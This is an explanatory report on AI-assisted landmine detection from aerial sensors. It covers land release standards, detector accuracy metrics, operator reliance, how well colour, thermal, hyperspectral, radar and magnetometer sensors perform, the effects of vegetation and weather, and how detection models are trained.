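# AI-assisted classification of mined land from aerial sensors: reliability and operator reliance

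## How land is judged to be mined, and what reliable detection means

AI-assisted classification of mined land is the use of software to find landmines and other explosive weapons in aerial images and sensor readings, so that people can decide which ground to treat as dangerous. These weapons are collectively called explosive ordnance, which covers mines, unexploded shells and rockets, submunitions (the bomblets that a cluster weapon scatters) and improvised devices. Demining charities, national authorities and army engineers all use broadly the same method. A drone or aircraft flies over the land, and a program trained on labelled examples, called the detector, marks objects that resemble weapons and gives each mark a confidence score. A person, called the operator, then reviews the marks and makes the decision.

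Landmine Monitor 2026, the yearly count from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded at least 6,929 casualties of mines and leftover ordnance in 2025. That is the highest annual total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, where the toll rose by more than half as people went home after the fall of the Assad government. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the total. Half of the civilians whose age was known were children, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026).

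Ukraine's prime minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, calls her country the most contaminated in the world. In April 2026 she put its "potentially dangerous" area at over 130,000 km² (UNN, *This year, Ukraine plans to demine almost 10,000 more hectares*), and *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* (Mukhina, 2026) gave 132,000 km² in October. Those figures count land where ordnance might lie, which is far more than anyone has confirmed as mined. Ukrainian military units cleared 1,804 hectares in October 2026 and found 336 items there, about one for every five hectares (LB.ua, *Міноборони*, 2026). At that pace, those units alone would need some 600 years to clear the whole area. Svyrydenko said that 40,700 km² had already come back into use since the full-scale invasion, and that farmland cleared under the state demining programme made up only 151 km² of it. Other bodies clear land too, but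 most of the 40,700 km² presumably came back because someone concluded, without searching every metre, that it was safe. Aerial images are part of the evidence for such conclusions.

### From suspicion to release

*Land Release* (2009, amended 2019), an international standard issued by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), defines land release as the whole process of finding where ordnance lies, marking its limits and removing it, until neither the ordnance nor the suspicion of it remains. The standard requires "all reasonable effort", which ends where further work would take more resources than the likely results justify. Non-technical survey normally comes first. A team gathers evidence without entering the suspected ground, by interviewing residents and former soldiers, reading military records and looking at the land from outside or above. Technical survey follows where doubt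 remains. It is a physical investigation with clearance or survey equipment (Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining [GICHD], 2011). Clearance removes or destroys all ordnance in a set area down to a set depth. Land can be released after any of these stages, and deminers call it "cancelled" after non-technical survey, "reduced" after technical survey and "cleared" after clearance.

UNMAS asks for the same level of confidence in all three cases. A survey team that cancels a field based on interviews and drone pictures has to be as sure that it is free of mines as deminers who have searched a field by hand.

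The team classifies land as a suspected hazardous area if it finds indirect evidence, such as unused farmland, second-hand accounts, old front lines or records of doubtful reliability. Land is a confirmed hazardous area if the evidence is direct, meaning visible ordnance or fragments, craters, mine signs, an accident at a known spot, or records that earlier operations have shown to be accurate. Fear alone does not count as evidence, nor does the fact that nobody could reach the place. The United Nations may since have revised the wording, because UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026) lists a session on implementing a new land release framework.

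The survey team draws each hazardous area on the map as a polygon, and the size of the polygon determines how much work follows. Kyaw Lin Htut describes this process in *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, using the example of Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organisation with nearly 400 operational staff in Ukraine. A non-technical survey team may spend hours or days on an area, a technical survey team weeks to months, and a clearance team months to years. Teams deliberately draw suspected areas larger than necessary as a safety buffer. A 50-metre buffer around a square minefield of one hectare gives a polygon of four hectares. If the other three hectares are empty, deminers may still have to search them while farmers stay off the land and another village waits for clearance. Between 2022 and 2025 the organisation surveyed over 1,100 km² in Ukraine and drew hazardous areas around some 51 km²,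 less than 5 per cent, so most of the useful work of survey is ruling land out.

Wrongly excluding mined land from a hazardous area can get people killed. Some ordnance also turns up after the process has been followed correctly, and UNMAS calls the danger that remains residual risk. UNMAS's *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021) gives several reasons why items stay behind: surveyors had incomplete information or never spoke to the women and children who knew the place, the equipment could not detect the item, a landslide moved it, or somebody was careless. Once someone has come across an item, the remedy is to reclassify the land, investigate the decision and send a team.

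The test for releasing land where a team found nothing is whether its efforts "could reasonably have been expected to find evidence of contamination" had there been any. Whether a search meets this test depends on how often it misses contamination. Suppose that one suspected field in five holds mines, and that a search finds evidence in 90 per cent of mined fields. If the search finds nothing in a field, the chance that the field holds mines falls from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent (0.02 divided by 0.82). If the search finds evidence in only half of mined fields, the chance falls only to about 11 per cent. An empty map therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing how often the search fails.

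### Where drone images enter, and who signs

Survey teams collect drone images during non-technical survey. Kyaw Lin Htut describes overlapping overhead flights at fixed altitudes that produce still photographs with coordinates, which software stitches into an orthomosaic, one large picture of the ground. Staff used to go through the imagery frame by frame and mark every suspected mine, fragment or crater by hand. Since December 2023, Norwegian People's Aid has also uploaded its images to two commercial services, SpotlightAI and Biodrone, whose detectors mark likely ordnance on the surface. By October 2025 it had run over a million images for 750 survey tasks through SpotlightAI, which yielded about 17,600 confirmed points. It has also run a small trial of survey with and without the software. The Serbian Mine Action Centre's *UAS application in NTS* (2026), course material from a 36-hour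 training in February 2026, covers using drone images to map suspected areas and later to plan clearance.

The operator labels each of the detector's points as confirmed, suspect or removed. A mine the detector misses does not appear in any list, so the operator will find it only by searching the images as well.

The survey team then puts the evidence into a hazardous area report, colleagues check the database entry, and the report goes to the national authorities. If the team finds no evidence at a site, it recommends removing the site from the national database. Finally, the national authority accepts the handover of the land, which under UNMAS's principles implies that the government considers the remaining risk tolerably low. The state also takes on responsibility for later victims. A demining organisation is in principle not liable for a missed mine if it followed the agreed procedure,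 but it is liable if it worked without accreditation, wilfully broke the standards or made gross procedural errors. These rules do not give the operator at the screen the final decision, but if the operator removes a point, the people who make the later decisions may never see it.

### Military routes and farmland

Army engineers use similar images for a different decision. A commander moving vehicles through mined ground needs one passable lane, perhaps within minutes and under fire, and does not need the fields on either side to be safe. Soldiers may accept a known risk on that lane because waiting is also risky. A farmer who gets a field back will plough all of it for decades and has no reason to make that trade-off.

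The two settings also differ in what happens to a doubtful mark. A humanitarian team can leave the polygon on the map and send a technical survey team next month, but a military engineer in a breach has to go round the spot, destroy it or drive on. False alarms waste money and keep land idle in humanitarian work, while in a breach they keep troops in the open for longer, and enough of them can close a route that was in fact free of mines. Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026), in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age*, accept that post-conflict clearance may be less urgent than wartime work. They add that the newest combinations of munition and fuse are still mostly confined to contested areas, where army disposal teams have high casualty rates. Humanitarian deminers will meet those devices later. The ground differs too, since an army may test a detector on a fresh battlefield and a charity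 may use one on a field after two summers of weeds.

### The main mines

Four factory-made mines illustrate the range of targets.

| Mine | Aimed at | Approximate size | Casing | Usual position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFM-1 | People | 12 cm long, 6 cm wide | Plastic | On the surface, after scattering from the air or by artillery |
| PMA-2 | People | 7 cm across, 6 cm high | Plastic, with very little metal | In the soil, with its star-shaped fuse at ground level |
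| TM-62 | Vehicles | 32 cm across, 13 cm high | Steel in the common TM-62M, plastic or other materials in variants | In the soil or on the surface |
| POM-3 | People | Somewhat larger than a tall drinks can | Metal | Upright on the surface, on spring legs |

The PFM-1, or "butterfly mine", has an irregular winged shape and comes in greens and browns. Seen from above, a TM-62 anti-vehicle mine covers more than ten times the area of a PFM-1, so a detector's success with anti-vehicle mines is poor evidence that it can find butterfly mines. Once soldiers have dug in a PMA-2, a Yugoslav design, a camera may be able to see only a few centimetres of its plastic prongs.

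The POM-3 makes it harder to check a mark because its seismic probe senses motion, so a deminer who walks up for a closer look may set it off. Hewitson and Timtchenko also point to old TM-62M mines with new programmable fuses, and to devices that respond to proximity, magnetic change or disturbance, some after a delay. Deminers traditionally moved a suspicious object from a distance to see whether it was safe, but that test proves little with such fuses. A closer look from a drone therefore becomes more valuable, as does a detector that raises few false alarms.

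Improvised mines fit none of these rows. According to Arab News, improvised mines that the victim sets off killed or injured 1,530 people in 2025, more than any other type. They have no standard shape, size or casing for a detector to learn.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector searches 1,000 squares of ground, of which 50 hold a mine. Each square ends up in one of four groups.

| | Mine present | No mine |
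|---|---|---|
| Detector marks the square | 40 hits | 60 false alarms |
| Detector leaves it blank | 10 misses | 890 correct rejections |

Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. The miss rate is the remainder, 20 per cent. Precision is the share of marks that are real targets, here 40 of 100, or 40 per cent. A false alarm is a mark where there is no target. The table has 60 false alarms across 950 empty squares, a rate of 6.3 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all squares that the detector gets right, is 93 per cent, but this measure is nearly useless here because a program that never marked anything would score 95 per cent.

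Precision depends on how many mines there are to find, so a figure measured in one place is a poor guide to another. On ground where only 5 squares in 1,000 hold a mine, the same detector, with unchanged recall and false-alarm rate, produces 4 hits and about 63 false alarms, and its precision drops from 40 per cent to 6. Test sets usually contain many mines because researchers put them there, whereas most surveyed land contains none. Operators in the field should therefore expect many more false alarms for each mine found than the published precision suggests.

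The detector gives each mark a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold and sees only marks that score above it. A lower threshold raises recall and adds false alarms. If the loss from a miss is *m* and the loss from a needless check is *c*, a mark is worth checking whenever the probability that it is real exceeds *c*/(*c* + *m*). When a miss is a hundred times as bad as a needless check, any mark with a probability above about 1 per cent is worth checking. If checking means halting a column under fire, and that is a tenth as bad as a miss, the figure rises to about 9 per cent. This rule applies to the true probability that a mark is real. A confidence score gives that probability only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80 per cent of marks with a score of 0.8 are real.

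Papers on detection often give a single figure, mAP@50, which stands for mean average precision at 50 per cent overlap. The detector draws a box around each object, and the evaluation compares it with a box that a person drew beforehand. The detector's box counts as a hit if the area the two boxes share is at least half the total area they cover together. The evaluation then ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and, at each new hit, calculates precision, the share of boxes up to that point that are hits. If there are two mines and the detector's three boxes rank as a hit, a false alarm and a hit, precision is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. (Some programs smooth the precision curve before averaging.) The mAP@50 is the mean of average precision over all types of object.

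Because mAP@50 is averaged over mine types, it can hide poor performance on one of them. A score of 0.95 on the TM-62 and 0.55 on the PFM-1 averages to 0.75. It also summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, while an operator works at one. Small position errors on small objects can lower the score too. If a mine fills a box 10 pixels square and the detector's box sits 4 pixels to the side, the overlap is 60 square pixels out of 140, or 0.43, and the evaluation records both a false alarm and a miss. For a butterfly mine the error on the ground is about five centimetres, and a deminer would count it as a find. A detector with a high mAP@50 may therefore have low recall on the mine that matters, and one with a low mAP@50 can still be useful. Recall for each type of mine, at a stated threshold and with the number of false alarms per hectare, is more informative for an operator.

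### Trust and reliance

Even when a detector's recall is known, its marks have no effect until a person acts on them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides the system's advice, which an observer can record. People can rely on a system they distrust. For example, an engineer with three minutes to choose a route may distrust the detector but follow it anyway because nothing else is available.

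Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. When a detector leaves ground unmarked, that is also advice, so each failure takes two forms. An operator over-relies by confirming a false alarm, which enlarges the polygon, or by passing over an unmarked square that holds a mine. An operator under-relies by removing a correct mark, or by searching all the unmarked ground again when the detector was right. In the humanitarian setting, the dangerous errors are passing over an unmarked square that holds a mine and removing a correct mark. The software records only the removal.

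Counting how often people agree with the software will not reveal any of this. In the table above, an operator who accepts every mark and every blank is right 930 times in 1,000 without using any judgement, and lets all 70 errors through. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour and kept 22 of 729 search results. Twenty of the 22 tested novices. Twenty also used a sequential design, in which people typically answer before they see the advice, so that the experimenter can tell whether it changed their minds. By contrast, an operator at Norwegian People's Aid is a trained specialist who reviews marks that the detector has already placed.

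## What each aerial sensor records and what hides a mine from it

Software or an operator can find a mine in the data only if the sensor recorded some difference between the mine and the ground around it. Cameras record light from the surface, so they show only what lies there. Radar and magnetometers can register buried objects, but each responds only to certain materials, and the signal is weak by the time it reaches a drone.

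### Colour cameras and ground resolution

An ordinary camera measures reflected sunlight in three broad bands: red, green and blue. A mine stands out by its colour, its outline and the shadow it casts. How much of the outline survives depends on the ground sampling distance, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera that points straight down, it is

sensor width × flight height ÷ (image width in pixels × focal length).

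For a given camera, the width of ground each pixel covers depends only on the drone's height. If the drone flies twice as high, each pixel covers twice the width, and a mine fills a quarter as many pixels.

In *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation* (2025), Jasper Baur and Frank Nitsche calculate that a DJI Mavic 3E, a small survey drone, captures a 250 cm² mine in 54 pixels from 80.7 metres. Each pixel therefore covers a width of about 2.15 cm on the ground, or 0.27 mm per metre of height. The table applies this rate to a PFM-1 butterfly mine, which is 12 cm long and 6 cm wide.

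| Flight height | Ground per pixel | Pixels along the mine | Pixels across it | Pixels on the mine, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0.32 cm | 37 | 19 | 700 |
| 60 m | 1.6 cm | 7 | 4 | 28 |

The last column gives an upper limit because the winged shape does not fill its rectangle. The higher flight covers a strip five times as wide, so the pilot needs about a fifth as many flight lines.

Baur and Nitsche used a seeded test field, where inert weapons lie at recorded positions, to learn how many pixels are enough. The Demining Research Community, an American non-profit, runs the field in Pawnee, Oklahoma, with Oklahoma State University. It holds 143 objects, including grenades, projectiles, submunitions, 27 anti-personnel mines, some scrap metal and only two anti-tank mines. Baur and Nitsche graded each visible object on the AIU index. An *anomaly* merely differs from its background.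 An *identifiable anomaly* has a shape, size or other typical feature that a trained analyst can recognise, and a *unique identifiable anomaly* is also unlikely to be mistaken for anything else. A mortar round can reach the top level at fairly low resolution, but a PMN-1 mine almost never does because it looks like a hockey puck from above.

In colour images, every object was visible at least as an anomaly at 23 pixels and could be identified at 125, but only about 60 per cent were unique even at 250. A PFM-1 seen from 60 metres covers at most 28 pixels, so an analyst could notice it but often not identify it. At 12 metres it covers far more than 125 pixels. Yet on one flight at that height, the only two objects that Baur and Nitsche could not identify were PFM-1 mines, which were the same colour as the soil and blended into it.

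Across six colour flights at 12 metres, inspectors identified 96.6 per cent of 382 sightings. This figure overstates the camera's performance because it excludes objects that soil or plants covered completely, and because the inspectors already knew which positions to check, which is easier than searching. Most of the sightings also came from flights made on the day the objects were laid, when inspectors identified 320 of 322. Surveyors usually work on land where the objects have been in place much longer. In a field laid a year earlier, inspectors identified only 24 of the 33 objects that were still visible, mostly because plants and dirt partly covered the rest.

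### Thermal cameras and the daily cycle

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, often at wavelengths of 7.5 to 13.5 micrometres. It needs no daylight. Warm surfaces radiate more than cool ones, and some materials radiate more than others at the same temperature. A mine shows up when it looks warmer or cooler than the soil beside it. This contrast changes through the day because the mine and the soil heat up and cool down at different rates.

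A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the contrast disappears at certain hours. Suppose the soil surface swings 15 °C above and below its daily average and is hottest at 13:00, while a mine swings 12 °C around the same average and is hottest at 14:00. If both temperatures follow smooth daily waves, the soil is 4.6 °C warmer than the mine at about 10:10 and 4.6 °C cooler at about 22:10. The two temperatures are equal at about 4:10 and 16:10, which engineers call thermal crossover. For about 50 minutes before and after each crossover, the difference stays below 1 °C, and a small object is hard to separate from the natural patchiness of the ground.

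The hour of crossover depends on the mine. If another mine's temperature swings 18 °C and peaks at the same time as the soil's, its crossovers fall at 7:00 and 19:00. Cloud, wind and damp soil also shift the times. This may be why the advice on when to fly conflicts. Baur and Nitsche cite earlier work in which contrast was better just after sunrise or before sunset. Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025), in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, attribute poor results late on a January afternoon to crossover.

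Over the Oklahoma field, thermal images showed 96 per cent of 247 sightings as anomalies, but Baur and Nitsche could identify only 26 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent were unique. Most objects appeared as warm blobs that looked like patches of disturbed soil. This is partly because thermal cameras have fewer pixels. At the same height, each thermal pixel covered 0.90 cm on average, compared with 0.27 cm for colour. But thermal images also did worse than colour images with the same number of pixels on the target. At 200 pixels, Baur and Nitsche could identify about 60 per cent of objects in thermal images. A thermal survey therefore has to fly lower, which makes it take longer to cover the same land, and it still collects less information about each object.

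### Colour and thermal images combined

Drones can carry both colour and thermal cameras, and software can overlay the two images. In *AMLID*, Gallagher and Oughton (2025) published a dataset for testing this. They flew a drone over 21 types of inert mine, all on the surface, at a site in Leavenworth, Kansas. They flew at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres, in January and May, after sunrise, at noon and before sunset. They then overlaid the thermal image on the colour image at eleven strengths, from 0 to 100 per cent thermal, so the 12,078 images show 1,098 separate scenes. The 1,320 test images come from 120 scenes, five for each combination of height, month and time of day.

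Gallagher and colleagues trained 27 detectors on different parts of this dataset, using three versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detection programs. The table gives average precision at 50 per cent overlap, averaged over all detectors and blends.

| Height | Plastic anti-tank | Metal anti-tank | Plastic anti-personnel | Metal anti-personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 89% | 87% | 45% | 40% |
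| 10 m | 72% | 54% | 17% | 17% |
| 15 m | 59% | 43% | 8% | 15% |
| 20 m | 50% | 41% | 7% | 4% |

Recall fell from 77 per cent at 5 metres to 41 per cent at 20 metres, the greatest height. Much of this decline comes from lower resolution. The colour camera spread a 145-degree view across 1,920 pixels, which works out to between 2 and 3 cm of ground per pixel at 20 metres. The Mavic 3E gets the same resolution from roughly 90 metres. The heights in the table therefore do not apply to other drones, although the gap between large and small mines probably does.

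The study's main score is 86.8 per cent, for the newest YOLO version. That version scored 70, 55, 22 and 20 per cent on the four mine types. No average of these can exceed 70, so the main score must come from a different calculation, possibly one that ignores which type of mine the detector named. Two thirds of the labels in the test set were plastic anti-tank mines, the easiest type, which would also raise a score that pools all mines.

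Adding thermal images to colour ones made almost no difference. Averaged over mine types, the detectors scored 51.1 per cent on colour alone, 51.2 per cent with 10 per cent thermal mixed in, and 14.5 per cent on thermal alone. Gallagher and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 per cent thermal, but a difference of 0.1 points on 120 scenes could easily be due to chance. When they compared YOLO with three other detector designs, two of the four did best with no thermal.

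The effect of season and hour is less clear. Noon in May was the worst condition for the 27 detectors, and January was generally better than May. At 5 metres, however, the noon scores were about 95 per cent on the main measure in both months. The gap appeared only at greater heights, with the May score falling to 45.5 per cent at 20 metres. Late afternoon in January was the best condition in this test but the worst in the comparison of four designs, which used the same images. Temperature, light and plant growth changed together between January and May, so their effects cannot be separated in these data. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that plastic mines hold heat differently from soil, but they are inconsistent about whether plastic conducts heat well or, as is correct, poorly.

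The dataset includes the TM-62 but not the PFM-1, PMA-2 or POM-3. Gallagher and Oughton note that all the mines lay on the surface at a single site with fairly uniform soil, and that a detector trained there may need further training for other terrain. They report no flights in rain or over snow.

### Multispectral and hyperspectral cameras

A multispectral camera records light in several bands, usually including near infrared, which the eye cannot see. Healthy leaves reflect near infrared strongly, whereas soil, paint and plastic mostly reflect less of it. A green mine that blends into grass to the eye may therefore look dark in near infrared. This contrast depends on live vegetation, so it is weaker among dry stalks or on bare earth.

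Baur and Nitsche tested a four-band camera at the Oklahoma field a year after the objects were laid. Each pixel covered 1.17 cm, about four times as much as in the colour images. They graded each band separately, and 83 per cent of sightings were anomalies, 42.5 per cent were identifiable and none was unique. The test therefore did not measure what the bands can show in combination, which is the main reason for using such a camera.

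A hyperspectral camera records hundreds of narrow bands, so each pixel has a detailed curve of brightness against wavelength. Materials that look alike to the eye can have different curves, and software can search the image for pixels that match a known material's curve. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection*, tested this on seven butterfly mines in the same Oklahoma field, imaged in 272 bands. Together, the mines covered 248 pixels.

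Four of the five methods that Lekhak and colleagues compared are statistical and need only a reference curve for the mine. The simplest, the Spectral Angle Mapper, treats the curves of the pixel and the mine as two arrows in 272-dimensional space and measures the angle between them. Brightness affects an arrow's length but not its direction, so a shadow changes the angle little. The Adaptive Cosine Estimator, or ACE, also measures an angle, but first rescales the data so that ordinary variation in the background counts for less. The Matched Filter and Constrained Energy Minimization add up the bands with weights that favour the mine's curve and suppress the background. The fifth method is a small neural network trained on pixels from five of the mines. They tested all five methods on the remaining two mines.

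| Method | Area under the curve | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Angle Mapper | 0.797 | 0.144 |
| Matched Filter | 0.982 | 0.358 |
| Constrained Energy Minimization | 0.983 | 0.589 |
| ACE | 0.989 | 0.691 |
| Neural network | 0.982 | 0.814 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a random mine pixel scores higher than a random background pixel. Four methods come close to the maximum of 1, but their average precision differs by more than a factor of two because mine pixels are rare. Two mines would cover around 70 of the test area's 225,000 pixels, so a method that falsely marks 1 per cent of the background has a precision of 3 per cent at best.

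On the larger region that contained all the ordnance, some 5.9 million pixels, the best statistical method reached an average precision of only 0.226. The Matched Filter reached 0.043, with an area under the curve of 0.994. Many of the false alarms came from the white-and-black markers that surveyors put out to align images. Lekhak and colleagues could not explain these, since the markers' spectra do not resemble the mine's. Others came from objects that were not PFM-1 mines, some of them presumably other ordnance that an operator would still want to find.

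The network has the best average precision, but it was tested on only two mines, which lay next to the training mines in the same image. Lekhak and colleagues did not run it on the larger region, where the false alarms were worst, and they left out other types of mine. PFM-1 casings vary in colour, so a reference curve from one may not fit another.

### Laser scanners, radar and magnetometers

A laser scanner, or lidar, measures the height of the ground at each point by timing the return of light pulses. It needs no sunlight, and some pulses reach the soil through gaps in the leaves. A mine a few centimetres high barely stands out from the roughness of the surface, so lidar is better suited to finding trenches, craters and earthworks. *Comparative analysis of UAV-based LiDAR and photogrammetric systems* (Storch, Kisliuk and colleagues, 2025) compared two drone-borne laser scanners with a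 system that derives height from overlapping photographs, to find such traces in a historical conflict landscape. A trench line alone is only enough to classify land as a suspected hazardous area.

Radar sends out radio waves and records the echoes. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from along the flight path into an image, and it works through cloud and in darkness. A team in Oklahoma flew such a radar at 122 metres, using the Ku band, whose waves, about 2 cm long, penetrate little soil or foliage. Ground-penetrating radar uses longer waves to detect buried objects. It responds to differences in electrical permittivity, a measure of how strongly a material polarises in an electric field, so it can detect plastic. IEEE's *Landmine detection* explains that a buried mine appears as a hyperbola when the antenna moves across it. The echo returns after a time of 2√(*d*² + *x*²)/*v*, where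 *d* is the mine's depth, *x* its horizontal distance from the antenna and *v* the speed of the wave in soil. This time is shortest when the antenna is directly above the mine and grows on either side.

The strength of the radar echo depends on the soil. If the permittivity is 9 for damp soil and 3 for plastic, the boundary between them reflects about 27 per cent of the wave's amplitude. In dry sand, with a permittivity of 4, it reflects only 7 per cent. Dampness therefore raises the contrast, but very wet soil, particularly clay, absorbs the wave before it returns. Good Good Good's *Land mines from former conflicts still kill civilians in 57 countries* notes that radar performs poorly in wet or uneven terrain. Shallow mines are also hard to detect because their echoes overlap with the echo from the surface. A 400 MHz pulse, the frequency of the cart-mounted radar at Oklahoma, lasts roughly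 2.5 billionths of a second, and in damp soil the echo from a mine 5 cm down arrives only 1 billionth of a second after the surface echo.

A magnetometer passively measures the Earth's magnetic field, which iron and steel distort. A TM-62M in its steel casing is a good target, while a PMA-2 or PFM-1 has too little metal to register. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance from the object. A drone that descends from 1.0 metre to 0.5 metres receives a signal eight times as strong from an object on the surface, but five times as strong from one buried 20 cm deep.

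*Comparative Analysis of UXO Detection* (Andriksons and Dobrovolskiy, 2025) compares two magnetometers flown over the Oklahoma field for SPH Engineering, which makes one of them. Of 131 objects, many of which contained no iron, the instruments picked up 20 and 21 from a height of 1.0 metre, and 43 and 41 from 0.5 metres. One instrument also flew at 0.2 metres and picked up 57. The interpreter chose signals without seeing the positions of the objects. The analysts then looked for objects within 1 metre of each signal, but the objects lie only 1 metre apart in one direction and 2 metres in the other. About 96 per cent of the points in such a grid are within a metre of an object, so a signal from one of the many stray fragments on this old explosives range could easily be counted as a find. The finds included two mobile phones, which are typical of what a magnetometer picks up near a village.

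Ukraine's Defence Ministry is training its deminers to fly magnetometers, according to *Demining from air* (2026). A magnetometer is most useful where the expected ordnance is steel and the ground is open enough to fly just above it.

### Nine kinds of sensor on one field

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the targets and the ground differ. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) reduces this problem by grading 34 datasets from the same Oklahoma field with the AIU index. Five universities, two companies and the Demining Research Community collected the data with nine kinds of sensor. The paper is a preprint from May and has not yet been peer reviewed.

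| Sensor | Target | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera on a drone | On the surface | 94.8% (45.4% unique) |
| Handheld metal detector or magnetometer | Buried, containing iron | Over 95% |
| Handheld metal detector or magnetometer | Buried, plastic | Under 10% |
| Ground-penetrating radar on a cart | Buried, plastic | 55.6% |
| Ground-penetrating radar on a drone | Buried, plastic | 18.2% |

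The colour camera, the cheapest of the airborne sensors, was the best for ordnance on the surface. Buried plastic mines remain hard to detect. Only radar could find them, and it did better from a cart than from a drone. Someone has to push the cart over the ground, which on a live minefield is possible only where deminers have already made the ground safe. The drone carried its radar half a metre up, and at that height the ground reflects much of the wave's energy before it reaches a mine. The cart and the drone also covered separate plots, and the field holds only about 150 objects in all, so the two radar percentages rest on few targets.

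Baur's doctoral thesis, *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection* (2025), reaches the same practical conclusion from these datasets, which is to use a colour camera on a drone for the surface and a handheld metal detector below ground. Finding nothing in the drone images is therefore some evidence that the surface is clear of ordnance, but almost no evidence that the ground is free of buried mines.

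All the data come from one place, with silty soil and objects no deeper than about 20 cm. According to the catalogue, every flight took place in May or June, so the data include no snow, frozen ground or autumn leaves. The optical cameras flew at between 10 and 21 metres, low enough to make small objects easier to detect. The objects are also packed far more densely than in a real minefield.

### Plants, weather and movement

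Baur's thesis calls vegetation potentially the most important consideration for detection from drones. Baur, Dewey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Effect of Vegetation Coverage on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles-Based Object Detection*, measured how vegetation affected a detector in nine settings, six of which appear below. They also built a model that uses plant height and density to estimate the share of 4 cm high objects the detector should still find.

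| Ground | Share under plants at least 4 cm high | Model's estimate | Ordnance detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare dirt | 1% | 99% | 95 of 100 |
| Gravel | 2% | 99% | 60 of 75 |
| Farm field | 4% | 98% | 60 of 72 |
| Grass and dirt | 6% | 98% | 77 of 100 |
| Flower field | 20% | 81% | 65 of 100 |
| High vegetation | 20% | 78% | 55 of 100 |

In the last row, plants of that height covered a fifth of the ground, and the detector missed 45 objects in 100. The model underestimated the miss rate in every setting. It accounts only for plants that block the view, but on gravel with almost no plants the detector missed one object in five, perhaps because stones resemble ordnance. A map based on this model would help a team choose where and when to fly, but it would give only a lower limit on the miss rate.

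A different viewing angle can reveal an object that a leaf hides from directly above. *MineInsight* (Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset from a ground robot that moves its cameras on an arm to get such angles. It contains about 38,000 colour frames, 53,000 frames that reach into short-wave infrared and 108,000 thermal frames. A drone covers much more land than a ground robot, and a drone survey also captures several angles. Baur and Nitsche overlapped their photographs by 80 per cent along the flight line and 75 per cent between lines, so each spot appears in about 20 of them. The stitched picture keeps only one view of each spot, so an operator who is unsure about one has reason to open the original photographs.

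Rain darkens soil and casings, leaves drops on the lens and splashes mud over small objects. It also evens out temperatures, so a thermal survey may have to wait until the ground has dried. Snow hides surface mines from every kind of camera. A magnetometer still works through snow, but a drone that flies half a metre above bare soil has to fly at 0.8 metres when there is 30 cm of snow, which cuts the signal to a quarter. Tall crops also weaken the signal because the drone has to fly above them.

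Low sun casts long shadows, which can make a small object easier to see by showing its height, or can hide it in the dark beside a hedge. Strong light can cause glare from bright surfaces, which may be why Baur and Nitsche could not identify one of the objects in their three-month-old field. Early and late in the day, the bigger problem is dim light. In Kansas, Gallagher and Oughton measured 3,716 lux after sunrise in January and 83,600 lux at noon in May, 22 times as much. In dim light the camera needs a longer exposure, and the drone moves while the shutter is open. At 5 metres per second, an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second smears the image by 5 mm, less than two pixels for a Mavic 3E at 12 metres. An exposure of 1/200 of a second smears it by 2.5 cm, or eight pixels, and a PFM-1 is only 19 pixels wide. Flying more slowly reduces the smear, but the drone then covers less land on each battery.

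## How detection software is trained and how it performs on unfamiliar ground

A detector marks only what resembles its training examples, so it can miss a mine that fills hundreds of pixels in a sharp photograph. Its performance on a new field depends on where its developers collected those examples, how carefully they labelled them and how much the new field differs from the ones in the examples. One detector described below found 70 per cent of the mines in pictures from Italy and 18 per cent of those in pictures from the United States.

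### From labelled images to marks on a screen

Training starts with pictures in which people have drawn a box around each visible mine and recorded its type. Everything outside the boxes counts as background. Pictures of mines are scarce, so developers usually take a network that already recognises everyday objects and train it further on mines, a step called fine-tuning. A common starting point is COCO, a public collection of over 300,000 images with 80 classes of object (Dudnik, Kolisnyk and colleagues, 2026).

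The network predicts boxes for a small batch of pictures, and a formula called the loss measures how far these predictions are from the labels. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch. In the YOLO versions that Dudnik and colleagues compare, the loss has three parts, which cover how well the box fits the object, whether the type is right, and how precisely the network places the edges of the box.

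If the network gives a box a probability *p* of holding a mine, the simplest form of the loss for the object's type is −ln *p* when the label says mine and −ln(1 − *p*) when it says background. A labelled mine with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. If the labeller overlooked the mine, it counts as background, so the correct score of 0.9 adds 2.30 and training lowers the network's scores for similar mines.

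Developers score the network on a separate validation set after each pass through the training images, then keep the version that scored best. The published result comes from a test set, which should have played no part in training or in that choice.

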